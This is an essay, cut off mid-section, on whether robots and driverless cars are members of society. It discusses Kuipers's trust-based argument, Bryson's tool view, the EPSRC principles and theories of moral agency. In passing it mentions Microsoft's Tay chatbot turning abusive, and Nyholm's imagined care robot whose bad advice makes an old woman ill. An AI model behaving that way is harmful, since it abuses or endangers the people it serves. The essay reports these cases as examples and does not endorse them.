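# Robots and Driverless Cars as Members of Society

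## What does it mean to call a robot a member of society?

A driverless car is a road vehicle that drives itself, with no human driver responsible for steering or braking. A delivery robot is a small wheeled machine that carries goods along sidewalks. Both are robots, meaning machines that sense, decide and act in the physical world, and both work among people who never agreed to deal with them. For example, a pedestrian may come to a crosswalk where a driverless car has stopped. She has to decide whether to walk in front of it without a nod or a wave from a driver, and the car may have stopped for a reason that has nothing to do with her.

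Kuipers (2020), in *Perspectives on Ethics of AI*, asked how anyone could trust the car enough to do that. Benjamin Kuipers, a roboticist at the University of Michigan, has made the fullest case for treating such machines as members of society. A member of society, in this functional sense, is a decision-maker whose conduct others have to rely on and therefore hold to the society's norms. Calling the car a member is a claim about what people may demand of it, and doesn't give it a vote or imply that it has feelings.

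The argument uses a few ordinary words in fixed senses, most of which Kuipers set out in *Trust and Cooperation* (2022). An agent is anything, natural or artificial, that perceives its surroundings, builds an internal picture of them and acts within that picture to reach its goals. This definition is fairly broad, but Kuipers excludes the nodes of a computer network, which pass data along by looking up routes in a table, because they have too little freedom of decision. A driverless car that tracks a cyclist, predicts her path and picks a gap easily qualifies. Humans give the car its goals and planning methods, and those methods then produce smaller goals that nobody wrote down beforehand.

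An embodied agent is connected to its surroundings through its own body, sensors and motors, which is roughly how Rueß (2022) describes embodiment in *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems*. An individually embodied agent has one body, in one place at a time. Kuipers defines a society as a collection of agents that share an environment and interact, so that each agent's surroundings include what the others do. Cooperation is acting together for a common purpose or benefit.

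Kuipers borrows a definition of trust from management research, in which trust is a readiness to accept vulnerability because of "positive expectations of the intentions or behavior of another". The "or" means that a pedestrian can trust a car to behave well without any opinion on whether it has intentions. He uses "social norm" very broadly, for any regularity of behaviour that members of a society can count on when they make plans. The law against killing is a norm, and so is the understanding that customers in a café don't pocket the spare condiments.

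### The argument from trust

Kuipers (2018), in *How Can We Trust a Robot?*, starts from a society's need for trust and explains morality as a way of meeting it, whereas people usually think of trust as a result of moral behaviour. A society gets its resources from what its members do, and they produce far more together than apart because they can divide labour, share costs and spread risk. But cooperation is risky. A neighbour who spends a day helping to raise your barn may find that you are too busy to help with his. So people cooperate where they trust each other, and trust benefits them only where the others deserve it. A society uses norms to make its members trustworthy. Members learn from these norms how a trustworthy person acts and what to look for in others.

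Much of this cooperation is with no one in particular. A driver relies on oncoming drivers to stay on their side of a painted line, and in return she stays on hers even when it is slow. Before the early twentieth century people could drive anywhere on the road, so everyone had to go cautiously, and there were still jams and collisions. Requiring drivers to keep to one side made travel faster and safer for everyone and restricted them very little. Kuipers adds, citing the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, that trust also reduces how much people have to think. Without it, a pedestrian would have to plan for everything that every driver might do, and would never be able to cross the road.

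A pedestrian relies on the crosswalk whether a person or software is driving. If the software disregards the crosswalk, she loses what she would lose to a careless human driver, and if enough cars do it, she stops relying on crosswalks at all. So any decision-maker that others must rely on has to follow the norms they rely on. This requirement is practical. Kuipers wrote that a robot that cannot live up to the responsibilities of a member of society will lose the opportunity to take part. He granted that only the designer, the manufacturer and the owner would mind this loss, but he thought that was enough. He also did not think that a robot must be able to take moral responsibility, in the full human sense, before it can follow a norm.

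The step about trust is the most open to challenge. Carli and Najjar (2021), in *Rethinking Trust in Social Robotics*, report that scholars in ethics and philosophy have argued that humans should not trust robots, while engineers treat trust as the key to getting people to accept them. They advise asking how much trust in a robot is suitable, and for which purpose. Kuipers has come to agree partly with the doubters. The definition of trust he borrowed assumes a trustee who could take advantage of you but doesn't. In *AI and Society* (2023), however, he said that for now trusting an AI's decisions is like trusting a climbing rope, in that one depends on its performance.

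That is a large concession, and it is hard to reconcile with calling a robot a member of society, since nobody calls a rope one. But the comparison is imperfect, because a climber can test her rope before she leaves the ground, whereas what the car does next depends on how its software interprets the pedestrian at that moment, in a situation that nobody tested. The pedestrian's position is somewhere between the climber's and that of someone facing a human driver. She does rely on a decision made at the time, which is all that Kuipers's conclusion requires.

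### The Prisoner's Dilemma

There is a specific reason to fear that an artificial agent will not be trustworthy by default, and it lies in how AI researchers usually define a good decision. The field's leading textbook tells a rational agent to choose the action *a* with the highest expected utility:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s′* | *a*, *e*) × U(*s′*)

Here *e* is the agent's evidence, P is the probability that the action leads to the outcome *s′*, and U is how much the agent values that outcome. U could in principle include the welfare of everyone in the world, but Kuipers observed that in practice it is usually the agent's own expected reward. He used a puzzle called the Prisoner's Dilemma to show the trouble this causes.

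The police hold two partners in crime in separate rooms and offer each the same deal. If you testify against your partner and he stays silent, you go free and he serves four years. If both of you stay silent, you each serve one year. If both testify, you each serve three. Staying silent is cooperating (with your partner) and testifying is defecting. With years in jail as negative numbers, yours first, the payoffs are:

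| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | −1, −1 | −4, 0 |
| **You defect** | 0, −4 | −3, −3 |

If your partner cooperates, you get −1 by cooperating and 0 by defecting. If he defects, you get −4 by cooperating and −3 by defecting. Defecting is better by one year in either case. His reasoning is the same as yours, so you both defect and serve six years in total, when you could have served two by both cooperating. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, a pair of choices from which neither player can gain by switching alone.

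Kuipers's remedy is to put trustworthiness into the utility. In *Trust and Cooperation* he gives each player +1 for cooperating and −1 for defecting, on top of the jail terms:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | 0, 0 | −3, −1 |
| **You defect** | −1, −3 | −4, −4 |

Cooperating now beats defecting by one, whether your partner cooperates (0 against −1) or defects (−3 against −4). Before the change, defecting was better by one in both cases. Two agents who each maximise their own utility will therefore both stay silent.

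Kuipers agrees with critics who object that this is no longer the Prisoner's Dilemma, and says the change is deliberate. He argues that when the supposedly rational choice is plainly worse than another available choice, the model of the situation has probably left something out. "It is the model that is wrong, not the math," he told Mackenzie in *A Focus on Trust*. Some critics want the model to include only objective quantities such as money or jail time. Kuipers responds with the example of poker, where an expert player estimates how willing an opponent is to bluff, and a program that considered only the value of the cards would play badly.

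Kuipers's poker analogy doesn't fully support his argument. Reading an opponent's character in poker changes the probabilities, the P in the formula, but not the value of the chips. In the original dilemma, changing the probabilities doesn't help, because defecting gains a player a year whatever the partner does. Even a player certain of the partner's good faith would do better by defecting. To get cooperation, Kuipers has to change the utilities, U, so that players either care about being trustworthy or lose something else by being untrustworthy.

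Cooperation is the better choice only if the reward for cooperating plus the penalty for defecting exceeds the most a player can gain by defecting. In the table above, the reward and penalty add up to 2 and the largest gain is 1. If the same prison sentences are counted in months, the largest gain becomes 12, and both players defect again. The version of the game in *AI and Society* pays 3 each for mutual cooperation, 1 each for mutual defection, and 5 to a lone defector while the other player gets 0. With a reward of 1 and a penalty of 1, a player whose partner cooperates gets 4 either way. Kuipers admits there that the fix is not robust to the values chosen.

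Others have tried keeping the payoffs the same but having the same players meet repeatedly, so that a player who betrays another loses something later. Kuipers finds these results fragile because they differ between finite and endless series of games. They also fit the crosswalk poorly, because the pedestrian may never see that car again.

Adding a bonus for trustworthiness is a weak solution to the prisoner's dilemma but much better advice for an engineer, because nobody can write that value into a human prisoner, whereas the people who build a driverless car choose what it optimises. If they count only the passengers' time, the car will do best by edging forward whenever a pedestrian hesitates, and pedestrians will learn not to step out. If they give enough weight to being dependable, the car will wait. The dilemma then passes to the company, which has to decide whether to accept the delays.

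### Robots, networks and corporations

In the 2020 chapter, Kuipers names three kinds of artificial members of society. One is robots with bodies of their own, such as driverless cars. Another is systems that have essentially no body and deal with enormous numbers of people at once, such as search engines, social networks and high-speed trading systems. The third is corporations, governments, churches, unions and other institutions that pursue goals and act in their own name.

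Corporations are the oldest case and the most useful for seeing how little "member" implies. Kuipers (2012), in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures*, points out that a corporation can own property, make plans, sign contracts and stand trial. It can also act against the most powerful human inside it, as Apple did when it pushed out its founder, Steve Jobs, in 1985. Yet Kuipers insists that a corporation is not a person. It feels neither pain nor guilt and so has no conscience, and it can split or merge in ways no human can, but he gives it responsibilities beyond obeying the law. So before he turned to robots, he had already described a kind of member that was neither conscious nor human. He still assigns the paper in his course on ethics for robotics (Kuipers, 2026, *Reading Assignments for CSE/ROB 543*).

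These kinds overlap. Google is a corporation that also runs a search engine, and a driverless car usually has a company behind it. But people want to rely on them for quite different things. With a social network, the concern is mostly how it handles information. Kuipers describes searching for a style of dining-room chair in one browser and then seeing ads for it on Facebook in another. He would like to trust that nobody combines such details into an intrusive profile of him, but he thinks the large internet companies do exactly that.

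A robot that shares a space with people poses different risks than a chatbot does, including physical harm. Rueß recalls Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that turned abusive soon after its public release, and notes that taking it offline solved the problem. Shutting down a robot after a collision would not undo the harm.

Robots can also have very little time to decide. A corporation can pass a proposal around its departments before it acts, but a driverless car has to respond to a child in the road at once, before anyone can appeal to a human. Speed alone doesn't set robots apart, because trading systems act even faster, but a car's mistake can injure someone rather than just lose money.

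Robots also raise a question of consent. People who join a social network at least click on an agreement, though Kuipers has little respect for such agreements. He cites an analysis of one "smart" thermostat, which found that a British customer had to read at least 13 legal documents to understand his legal position. A pedestrian who encounters a driverless car has not clicked on anything, and may have no contract with the company and no way to opt out except by staying off the street. The car may also serve its user well and the pedestrian badly. Rueß makes this point about robot companions, which can follow their owners' wishes faithfully and still act against the wishes of others. In traffic, the passenger's wish to arrive can conflict with the pedestrian's wish to cross, and only the passenger is a customer.

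### Can a robot recognise a rule as binding?

Kuipers defines a society as agents that share an environment and interact, so a driverless car is a member as soon as it is on the road. Kuipers also quotes a stricter definition from the philosopher John Rawls, who described a society as a more or less self-sufficient association of persons who "recognize certain rules of conduct as binding" and mostly follow them.

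A robot could meet part of Rawls's definition. Rawls requires compliance only "for the most part", and a car that keeps to its lane and stops at red lights complies at least as regularly as many drivers do. The word "persons" excludes robots, but it also excludes corporations as Kuipers describes them, so he must be reading that part of Rawls loosely.

The phrase "recognize as binding" is hard to apply to a machine. It could mean that a rule is stored in the machine and limits what it will do even when breaking the rule would save time, which engineers can arrange. It could also mean understanding that one owes something to the other people who keep the rule, and that they would have a fair complaint if one broke it. Stopping at every red light for a million miles would not show whether a car understands this. Which reading is right depends on what it takes to be a moral agent. The functional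 sense of membership leaves that question open, because it depends on whether others have to rely on the machine's conduct. They may have to do so long before anyone knows whether the machine recognizes anything.

### Is ethics for a society's survival?

Kuipers bases his argument about robots on a larger claim, that the function of ethics is to help a society survive and thrive by steering its members towards interactions that leave people better off in total and away from those that leave them worse off. He calls this a form of rule consequentialism, the view that one should judge moral rules by their results. Kuipers judges them by how the society fares in the long run, while other consequentialists would count the pleasures and pains of individuals.

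Plenty of morality, however, seems to have little to do with cooperation. The anthropologist Oliver Scott Curry and his colleagues argued that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation. They studied records of 60 societies and found that people almost everywhere praised the behaviours the researchers had predicted. Their critics cited sexual rules, the treatment of dead bodies and the treatment of cattle in India as counterexamples. Kuipers sides with the philosopher Allen Buchanan, who thinks that morality began as a support for cooperation and has since become more than that. Kuipers therefore claims only that ethics serves cooperation "among other things". This is sensible, but it means that a society's survival can't be the only test of a norm.

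Unjust societies are a worse problem, because they survive too. In *The Spread of Inequality*, Rogers, Deshpande and Feldman (2011) simulated small populations that shared food equally and others that divided it by class. In a steady environment, the equal societies stabilised, while the class societies crashed and died out more often but also sent out migrants more often and filled empty land faster. When harvests varied from year to year, the class societies also outlasted the equal ones, because the deaths in bad years fell on the lower classes and the upper classes survived. The model covers food and births but not trust, so it can't show that cooperation is useless. It does show that a society can last by means nobody would call ethical. *Pathways to social inequality* (2021), which compares 408 non-industrial societies, finds that class hierarchies are more probable where populations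 are larger, although this correlation doesn't show which came first.

Kuipers's account of fairness offers a reply of sorts. In the Ultimatum Game, one player proposes how to split $100, and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers tend to offer $40 to $50, and responders tend to reject less than about $30, giving up money to punish a stingy offer. Kuipers thinks whole societies behave like this, and that people who believe others have taken their share will eventually make their society collapse. The Cambridge researcher Luke Kemp argues something similar from history. His book *Goliath's Curse* gives inequality a pivotal role in the collapse of societies, according to the Fairness Foundation's *Cursed by inequality* (2025), and Stanford University (2026) reported a talk in which he argued that democracy makes societies more durable.

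Even if they are right that injustice is dangerous in the long run, the wrong done to a slave doesn't depend on whether the slaveholders' state eventually falls. Kuipers seems to recognize this. He concedes in *AI and Society* that trust, cooperation and a strong society for its own members don't guarantee that outsiders are treated decently, and in *Trust and Cooperation* that the norms that identify insiders also encourage racism against everyone else.

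The case for holding robots to norms doesn't depend on the larger claim about what ethics is for. A pedestrian needs to know what a car will do whether ethics exists for survival, for justice or for nothing in particular. But the case doesn't provide a way to tell good norms from bad ones. In a town where servants were expected to step off the sidewalk for their employers, everyone could rely on the custom, and it would prevent collisions. A delivery robot that learned the local norms by watching would keep going when it met a servant and make way for an employer. Its behavior would be predictable, but its designers would still have to decide whether to build it that way.

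## Why not treat robots simply as tools?

The tool view holds that robots are artefacts and that all duties and blame belong to the people who make, own or use them. If designers decide which customs a delivery robot follows, it may seem simpler to address every demand to the designers rather than the robot. The view's best-known defender is Joanna Bryson, an AI researcher who teaches ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin.

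### Bryson's argument

In *Robots Should Be Slaves*, Bryson (2010) explained that by "slaves" she meant "servants you own", which nobody should mistake for persons. She has since distanced herself from the word. In *clones should not be slaves*, a blog post she updated in 2021, Bryson (2015) granted that the metaphor may now seem insane and said it used to be common in electrical engineering.

Bryson argues that people control robots because they design, build, buy and run them, and determine their goals and behaviour, either directly or by deciding whether and how they learn. She therefore holds the operator responsible for any damage, or the manufacturer if the robot was badly made, as people already do with tools. She sees no technological reason to expect more moral agency from a self-driving gun than from a dishwasher.

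If people could blame the robot, they would excuse those who ought to take the blame. Bryson compares this to blaming the privates at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American guards abused detainees, and ignoring the chain of command above them. She also gives the everyday example of an unstaffed railway station. It usually works well, and may offer tickets in more languages than a small rural station otherwise would. But when a train misses its scheduled stop at six on a Sunday morning, nobody is there to apologise or to find you a taxi to the airport. The railway saves a wage, but passengers can now expect only what a machine can do, rather than what a reasonable person could do. Buyers choose how capable a machine to pay for, so they set the standard they have to meet.

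Bryson also worries that people will spend their limited time for relationships on machines instead of each other, and that calling machines "human" devalues real people. She allows for exceptions, because isolated old people do seem to be healthier with a dog. The argument about relationships matters more for companion robots than for a machine that passes you on the sidewalk, but the argument about responsibility applies to both.

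*A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* (Schmitz and Bryson, 2025) gives another reason why blaming the machine would be useless. Holding people responsible works because they mind losing money, status or years of their lives, and they can't choose to stop minding. Engineers could program a machine to respond to penalties, but they could remove that response just as easily, and so could its operator or a hacker. Some philosophers have proposed deleting misbehaving programs as a form of censure. Schmitz and Bryson compare this to swatting a fly, which nobody would call holding the fly responsible.

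### The British principles of robotics

In September 2010 two British research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and its counterpart for the arts and humanities, held a retreat on robots for people from technology, industry, law, the arts and social science. The group put its principles online in 2011, and Boden, Bryson and colleagues (2017), in *Principles of robotics*, later published them in a journal. They began with Isaac Asimov's fictional laws, which order a robot to avoid harming humans, to obey them and to protect itself. The group thought these laws unworkable, because no robot could know all the ways in which a person might come to harm. Its main objection, however, was that Asimov had addressed his laws to the robots. The group wrote five rules for people instead:

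1. Nobody should design a robot solely or primarily to kill or harm humans, except for national security.
2. Humans, not robots, are the responsible agents, and they should design and operate robots to comply with existing laws and rights, including privacy.
3. Robots are products, and their designers should make them safe and secure.
4. Robots are manufactured artefacts, and nobody should use an illusion of emotions or intent to exploit vulnerable users.
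5. It should be possible to find out who is responsible for any robot.

The fifth rule is the most useful for robots on a sidewalk. Britain keeps a register of who is responsible for each car, but the group noted that nobody had to register as the owner of a dog or cat. It preferred the car model for robots, especially those that roam outdoors, so that anyone with a complaint would know where to start. In *The meaning of the EPSRC principles of robotics*, Bryson (2016) recalled the academics' fear that companies and governments would exploit people's fondness for robots and set the machines up as responsible for human lives. The principles had some influence. Bryson (2025) writes in *piercing ai veil* that the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, later adopted almost identical principles for AI, although Britain has since taken its own page down.

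### What the tool view leaves out

Bryson's claim that people determine a robot's behaviour conflates setting the robot's task with making each decision involved in carrying it out. A delivery company chooses its robot's destination, but the software picks the exact spot where the robot stops. A dishwasher, by contrast, runs one of a few cycles that somebody wrote in advance. The company is still responsible for what its robot does, just as a dog's owner has to answer for a bite without having chosen whom the dog bites. So Bryson can keep her allocation of blame, but she has to accept that some decisions on the street are not any person's, and that other people must deal with them as they happen.

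Boddington (2016), in *EPSRC principles of robotics commentary on safety, robots as products, and responsibility*, argued that if humans are responsible and robots are not, as the principles state, then using robots replaces responsible agents with machines that can't be responsible. She argued that the principles had to address this problem, and that they should cover safety where robots are used as well as in their design and manufacture.

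A pedestrian who meets a robot on a narrow sidewalk wants to know whether it will let her past. She has only a few seconds to judge this, and can only go by how such robots usually behave. A robot's design file is little help to the people around it, and a register would only tell her whom to write to afterwards.

Showing that the robot worked as designed also doesn't settle a complaint, because the design may be bad. Defenders of the tool view are right that the designers are then to blame, but nobody can call the design bad without some idea of what the robot should have done, which has to come from the norms of the sidewalk. The second EPSRC rule supplies some of these norms by requiring compliance with existing law and rights, but it doesn't mention the courtesies that pedestrians also count on.

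Prescott (2017), in *Robots are not just tools*, objected for a different reason. He thought that the principles took the future of robotics for granted, and that coming robots would combine properties of tools with psychological capacities once thought unique to complex organisms. He accepted that most robots were still little more than tools, so this objection has limited force for a delivery robot. He also pointed to evidence that people treat robots as more than tools even when they are obviously machines. If so, telling people that a robot is only a product won't stop them from expecting it to behave decently.

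### A blocked kerb ramp

In an invented case, a delivery robot stops on a kerb ramp, the short slope between road and sidewalk, to wait for a gap in the traffic. A woman in a wheelchair is crossing the road towards the same ramp. The robot's software keeps it still whenever a person is within two metres, so once she gets close it can't move out of her way. The light changes, and she is stuck in the road until a passer-by drags the robot aside, even though every part of the robot worked as designed.

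| | Tool view | Member-of-society view |
|---|---|---|
| **What went wrong?** | The company put out a product whose stopping rule took no account of ramps. | The robot blocked a ramp that somebody needed. |
| **Who has a complaint?** | The woman, against the company. | The woman, and also other wheelchair users, who can now rely less on finding ramps clear. |
| **What can she demand?** | An apology and compensation from the company, and a name to complain to. | That the robot move at once. Afterwards, an apology and compensation from the company, since the robot can't provide them. |
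| **What must change?** | The design and testing, and perhaps the staffing. | The robot's conduct at every ramp. If it can't improve, it loses its place on the sidewalk. |

On either view, the woman was wronged, the company must make up for it, and the engineers must rewrite the stopping rule. So for most incidents, it makes little practical difference which view is right.

The verdicts can differ when nobody was careless. Suppose the company had tested the robot at thousands of ramps with wheelchair users, and glare from wet paint made it misread this one. If only human fault counts on the tool view, the incident is bad luck, like a branch falling across the ramp. On the member view, the robot still did something that nobody may do on a sidewalk, and the woman still has a complaint. A defender of the tool view can avoid this difference by holding the company responsible even when it was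 careful. Boden and colleagues come close to this, since they hold that one or more humans are always responsible when a robot's actions break the law. But on this version of the tool view, we first judge what the robot did and then look for the person who must answer for it, which is much of what the member view requires.

The tool view does better in other cases. Suppose that a company never tests its robots on ramps, and that one of them stops clear of the ramp by luck. Nobody can complain about the robot's conduct, but the company has already done wrong. The tool view also draws attention to a decision that the company made long before the robot reached the corner, which anyone who looked only at the robot's conduct could miss. A human courier would have seen the woman coming and stepped aside. The company chose a machine that couldn't do that, and saved the wage, much like the railway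 in Bryson's example.

### Neither tools nor persons

Bryson herself no longer thinks that "tool" describes every AI system. In their work on government offices, Schmitz and Bryson call the choice between tools and moral subjects a false dichotomy. A tool has a set purpose and gets its meaning from the person who uses it, whereas newer AI systems are general-purpose and partly autonomous. They compare such systems to the "muscles, sinews, and ligaments" of an institution, but hold that all the responsibility still belongs to humans. They use the term "ethics sink" for cases where responsibility disappears because people have mistaken a machine for a moral agent, and they blame this on how people design the technology and the institution around it. Giving up the word "tool" does little to weaken Bryson's argument, because it relies on human control and on the uselessness of punishing machines.

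In *Legal personality for artefacts breaks justice and democracy*, a reply to a correspondent who wanted to recognise AI persons, Bryson (2026) called the 2010 chapter early work and pointed to fuller recent papers. She maintained that nobody can build an artefact that is the peer of a human, and that giving responsibility to anything a company can manufacture and copy quickly makes it "just a vector of power for capital". This is a serious objection to treating robots as legal persons, but it mostly doesn't apply to Kuipers's proposal, because membership in his functional sense doesn't make a robot able to take the blame for its owner.

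The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also holds that robots are neither human nor mere tools, but his reasons concern trust. If a robot is only an instrument, trusting it means expecting it to work. He thinks this leaves out how trust usually arises. Many accounts of trust begin with separate individuals who weigh the risks and then decide whether to trust each other. In Coeckelbergh's account, people are already in social relations and often trust without deciding to. A robot that people live alongside can come to seem like something other than a thing, and trust can grow with the relationship.

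That is a believable description of a street where robots pass every day, since hardly anyone there will have read a safety report. But it explains why people trust the robots without showing that they should. The subtitle of *Should we Trust Social Robots?* (2025), *Trust without Trustworthiness*, describes this problem well. A wheelchair user who has come to trust the robots is worse off than a wary one if they block her ramp. Coeckelbergh holds that an entity's moral standing depends on how society sees it, and Schmitz and Bryson raise the related worry that a company could buy such standing with advertising. It could buy trust in the same way, by giving its robots friendly eyes.

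Other writers have looked for a category between tools and persons. Kate Darling suggests that people see robots as they see domestic animals. This fits the kerb ramp case quite well, because people can object to what a dog did and still make its owner pay for the damage. Ning and Ding (2026), in *Beyond Tools and Persons*, propose three classes of machine, each with its own rules. Machines with little social involvement would fall under stricter product liability, companions that form relationships with people would bring duties of care, and deeply integrated future systems would get limited legal personhood. A delivery robot that hardly speaks to anyone would probably belong to the lowest class. Yet the woman at the ramp needed something from the robot although she had no relationship with it. A scheme that relies so heavily on relationships can easily leave out what a robot owes to strangers.

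### Are a robot's duties shorthand for its makers' duties?

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) recommends that people stop asking what a person really is and look for the most useful way of talking about an entity's obligations. One simple way is to treat "the robot must keep ramps clear" as shorthand for "the people who build and run the robot must make sure it keeps ramps clear". The EPSRC group did much the same when it turned rules for robots into rules for people. Engineers also say that a car's brakes must stop it within a certain distance, without meaning that the brakes have obligations.

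The shorthand leaves out nothing that matters for blame or compensation. But people can easily weaken the demand when they translate it. "Keep ramps clear" requires a result, whereas designers may prefer a duty to take reasonable care, which they could fulfil while the ramp stays blocked. The translation also divides one duty among several people. The designer may have assumed that the operator would mark the ramps on a map, and the operator that the robot would detect them. The woman in the road shouldn't have to find out which of them was wrong, which is a good reason for the EPSRC group's register.

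The comparison with brakes is also imperfect. Engineers can check a stopping distance on a test track, but to keep a ramp clear, a robot has to judge whether somebody is about to use it and whether moving off the ramp would put the robot in the way of a car. The makers can't make all these judgements beforehand, so they have to build a machine that makes them on the spot. Their own duty therefore depends on a norm for the robot's conduct, which they have to work out before they can know what to build.

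The makers also have duties that a city would miss if it wrote rules only about how robots should behave. They have to answer the telephone and pay compensation, and they may have to keep their robots off sidewalks that are too narrow.

The greater danger is that people forget the phrase is shorthand. In *Don't blame AI for its mistakes*, the philosopher Jan Wasserziehr warns that the more people humanise AI systems, the more easily their creators can dodge responsibility. *Social Robots and Society* (Nyholm, 2023) describes an imagined care robot whose makers say it can look after an old woman's well-being. It gives her bad advice about what to wear for the weather, and she falls ill. When her family complains, the company points to small print in which it denies any blame and advises people to use the robot at their own risk.

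## Can a robot be a moral agent, or only act like one?

The makers of Nyholm's imagined care robot could fairly shift the blame to the robot only if a robot can deserve blame. Philosophers use the term "moral agent" for a being that can have moral duties and be blamed for breaking them. A healthy adult is a moral agent, but a toddler isn't, even though she can hurt people, because she doesn't yet understand what she owes them. She is a moral patient, a being to which others owe duties.

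*Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) lists several things that philosophers have meant by moral agency, including having obligations, answering to others and deserving praise or blame. These go together in an adult, but a machine such as a driverless car could perhaps have one and lack the rest.

### The standard argument

Philosophers who deny that robots can be moral agents usually argue along these lines:

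1. Nothing is a moral agent unless it has a certain mental capacity, which different writers take to be intention, understanding or consciousness.
2. Robots lack that capacity.
3. Therefore, robots are not moral agents.

Some writers argue that robots cannot be moral agents because they lack a capacity that moral agency requires. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument's strength depends on which capacity the writer chooses. In 2006, the philosopher of technology Deborah Johnson chose intention. She argued that computer systems have no mental states, and that even if they had some, they would lack the intentions to act that come from an agent's freedom. Kenneth Himma, in *Artificial agency, consciousness, and the criteria for moral agency* (2009), chose consciousness. He argued that praise and punishment are rational responses only to beings that can feel emotions such as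 pride and shame, so sophisticated computing is not enough.

Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, ties understanding to consciousness. In the philosophy of mind, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is physically identical to a person and behaves the same way, but has no experiences. In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) asks whether such a creature could be a moral agent. It could save a life or betray a friend, but it would feel neither joy nor guilt. Véliz argues that without sentience, the capacity to feel pleasure and pain, it couldn't understand what it means to hurt someone. If you ask a zombie to get off your foot because it is hurting you, it moves, but Véliz doubts that a creature that has never felt pain is responding to the reason you gave. She thinks that algorithms and robots are partial zombies, which do some of what people do but feel nothing. A robot that offers to carry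 someone's heavy shopping is following an instruction, because it doesn't know what aching arms feel like.

Intention is the weakest of the three foundations. Drivers often brake without noticing, which Semler takes as evidence that an action needs no accompanying experience. If an intention is mainly a plan that guides what one does next, a car that has picked a gap in the traffic has something very like an intention. It is also hard to maintain that the only intentions involved are the programmers'. Misselhorn (2022) points out in *Artificial Moral Agents* that chess programs play far better than their designers, who therefore can't have anticipated every move. Johnson's point about freedom needs a separate answer, which the philosopher Christian List has since tried to give.

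There is no good evidence that a driverless car feels anything, but whether a moral agent has to be conscious is a harder question. Semler thinks that a machine could know a great deal about pain without feeling it, including that people in pain want it to stop and that causing it is bad. Humans rely on this sort of knowledge too. Someone who has never been a refugee can see why it matters that another person is one, and people judge that it is wrong to make an octopus suffer even though nobody can imagine what its suffering is like.

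Véliz can answer such examples because she doesn't require anyone to have had the same experience as the person they might harm. Someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour because they know roughly what pain is. Semler objects that this extrapolation is unreliable, and that a person who has sometimes been sad shouldn't claim on that basis to understand depression.

That objection shows that a little experience can mislead, but not that a being with no experience would manage on information alone, since everyone in Semler's human examples feels something. Semler concedes that the claim is partly speculative, because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. The nearest thing to evidence is the case of psychopaths, who are often intelligent but show no guilt or sympathy. Véliz says they can't appreciate morality because they lack those feelings.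 Semler answers that they may just be bad moral agents, or that other defects in how they govern themselves may explain their behaviour, and the dispute remains unresolved.

A much stronger argument against counting the machines now on the road as moral agents is that they lack understanding. Semler borrows a test from the philosopher Alison Hills, based on what people can do when they understand a moral claim. For example, someone who understands that a driver shouldn't edge towards a hesitating pedestrian, because it scares her off a crossing she has every right to use, can follow that explanation, put it in their own words, and work out that much the same applies to revving an engine behind a slow cyclist. Software that merely attaches a penalty to edging forward can't do any of this. The car may treat the pedestrian well and the cyclist badly because nobody thought to add a penalty for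 revving. Adding a language model would supply explanations, but they would be evidence of understanding only if they influenced how the car drove.

Semler also suggests that anyone who has moral concepts can tell moral rules from conventions. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to the right in 1967, drivers didn't wonder whether the rule against hitting people might change too. A car's software can't represent that difference if it stores both rules as penalties of different sizes. Véliz similarly objects that the values of a machine that feels nothing are items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight.

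Véliz also wrote that nobody can persuade an algorithm with good reasons and that people can only program it one way or another. That was a fair description of the chess programs and recruitment filters she was discussing, but it is less true of language models, whose users regularly get them to change an answer by giving them a reason. So the standard argument succeeds against today's driverless cars because of particular things they can't do. It rules out all future robots as moral agents only if Véliz is right that understanding requires feeling.

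### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

The philosopher James Moor offered an alternative to a yes-or-no answer. He ranked machines by how far ethics enters into their workings:

| Kind | What qualifies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethical impact agent** | Its use has good or bad effects on people. | A digital watch that reminds its owner of appointments |
| **Implicit ethical agent** | Its designers built a moral concern, such as safety, into it. | An alarm that sounds when an aircraft gets too close to the ground |
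| **Explicit ethical agent** | It picks out morally relevant information, processes it and decides accordingly. | A robot vacuum cleaner with software that takes the lives of insects into account |
| **Full ethical agent** | It can do all that, and also has consciousness, free will and thoughts about the world. | An adult human |

The vacuum cleaner is a prototype that Misselhorn describes. She adds that designers can also build in vices, as in a slot machine that keeps people playing as long as possible. She doubts that the watch and the alarm are really agents, since whatever is good about them comes from their users or designers.

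A driverless car could be either an implicit or an explicit ethical agent. It is an implicit one if its designers set a minimum distance from cyclists and the car never goes below it. It is an explicit one if it weighs its passenger's delay against the risk of frightening an old man who is halfway across the road. Both cars might stop in the same place, so a bystander couldn't tell them apart.

Moor advised engineers to aim for explicit ethical agents. Misselhorn places these agents between Immanuel Kant's categories of acting in conformity with duty and acting from duty. A merchant who charges fair prices because honesty is good for business acts in conformity with duty, while one who does so because it is right acts from duty. An explicit ethical agent processes moral considerations as such, unlike the first merchant, but it has no will and no temptations for duty to overcome. Such an agent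 is commonly called a functional moral agent, meaning a system whose behaviour responds to moral considerations, whether or not it understands them or anyone can blame it.

Véliz holds that explicit and full ethical agents are the same, because nothing can identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately without sentience. Programmers can give a machine only stand-ins for moral reasons. For example, "Don't make people cry" is a decent stand-in for not causing suffering, but it fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmers can add an exception for that, but the machine will eventually meet a case they didn't foresee. Sparrow (2021), in *Why machines cannot be moral*, objects to the whole project of building ethics into machines, which he thinks rests on a mistaken idea of what ethics is.

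Engineers should take the problem with stand-ins seriously, but it doesn't show that Moor's third kind has no members. People also make mistakes in situations nobody prepared them for, and they are still moral agents. Semler adds that if rules can't capture morality, the problem is with programming machines with rules, and a machine without consciousness might deliberate in some other way.

### Agents without minds

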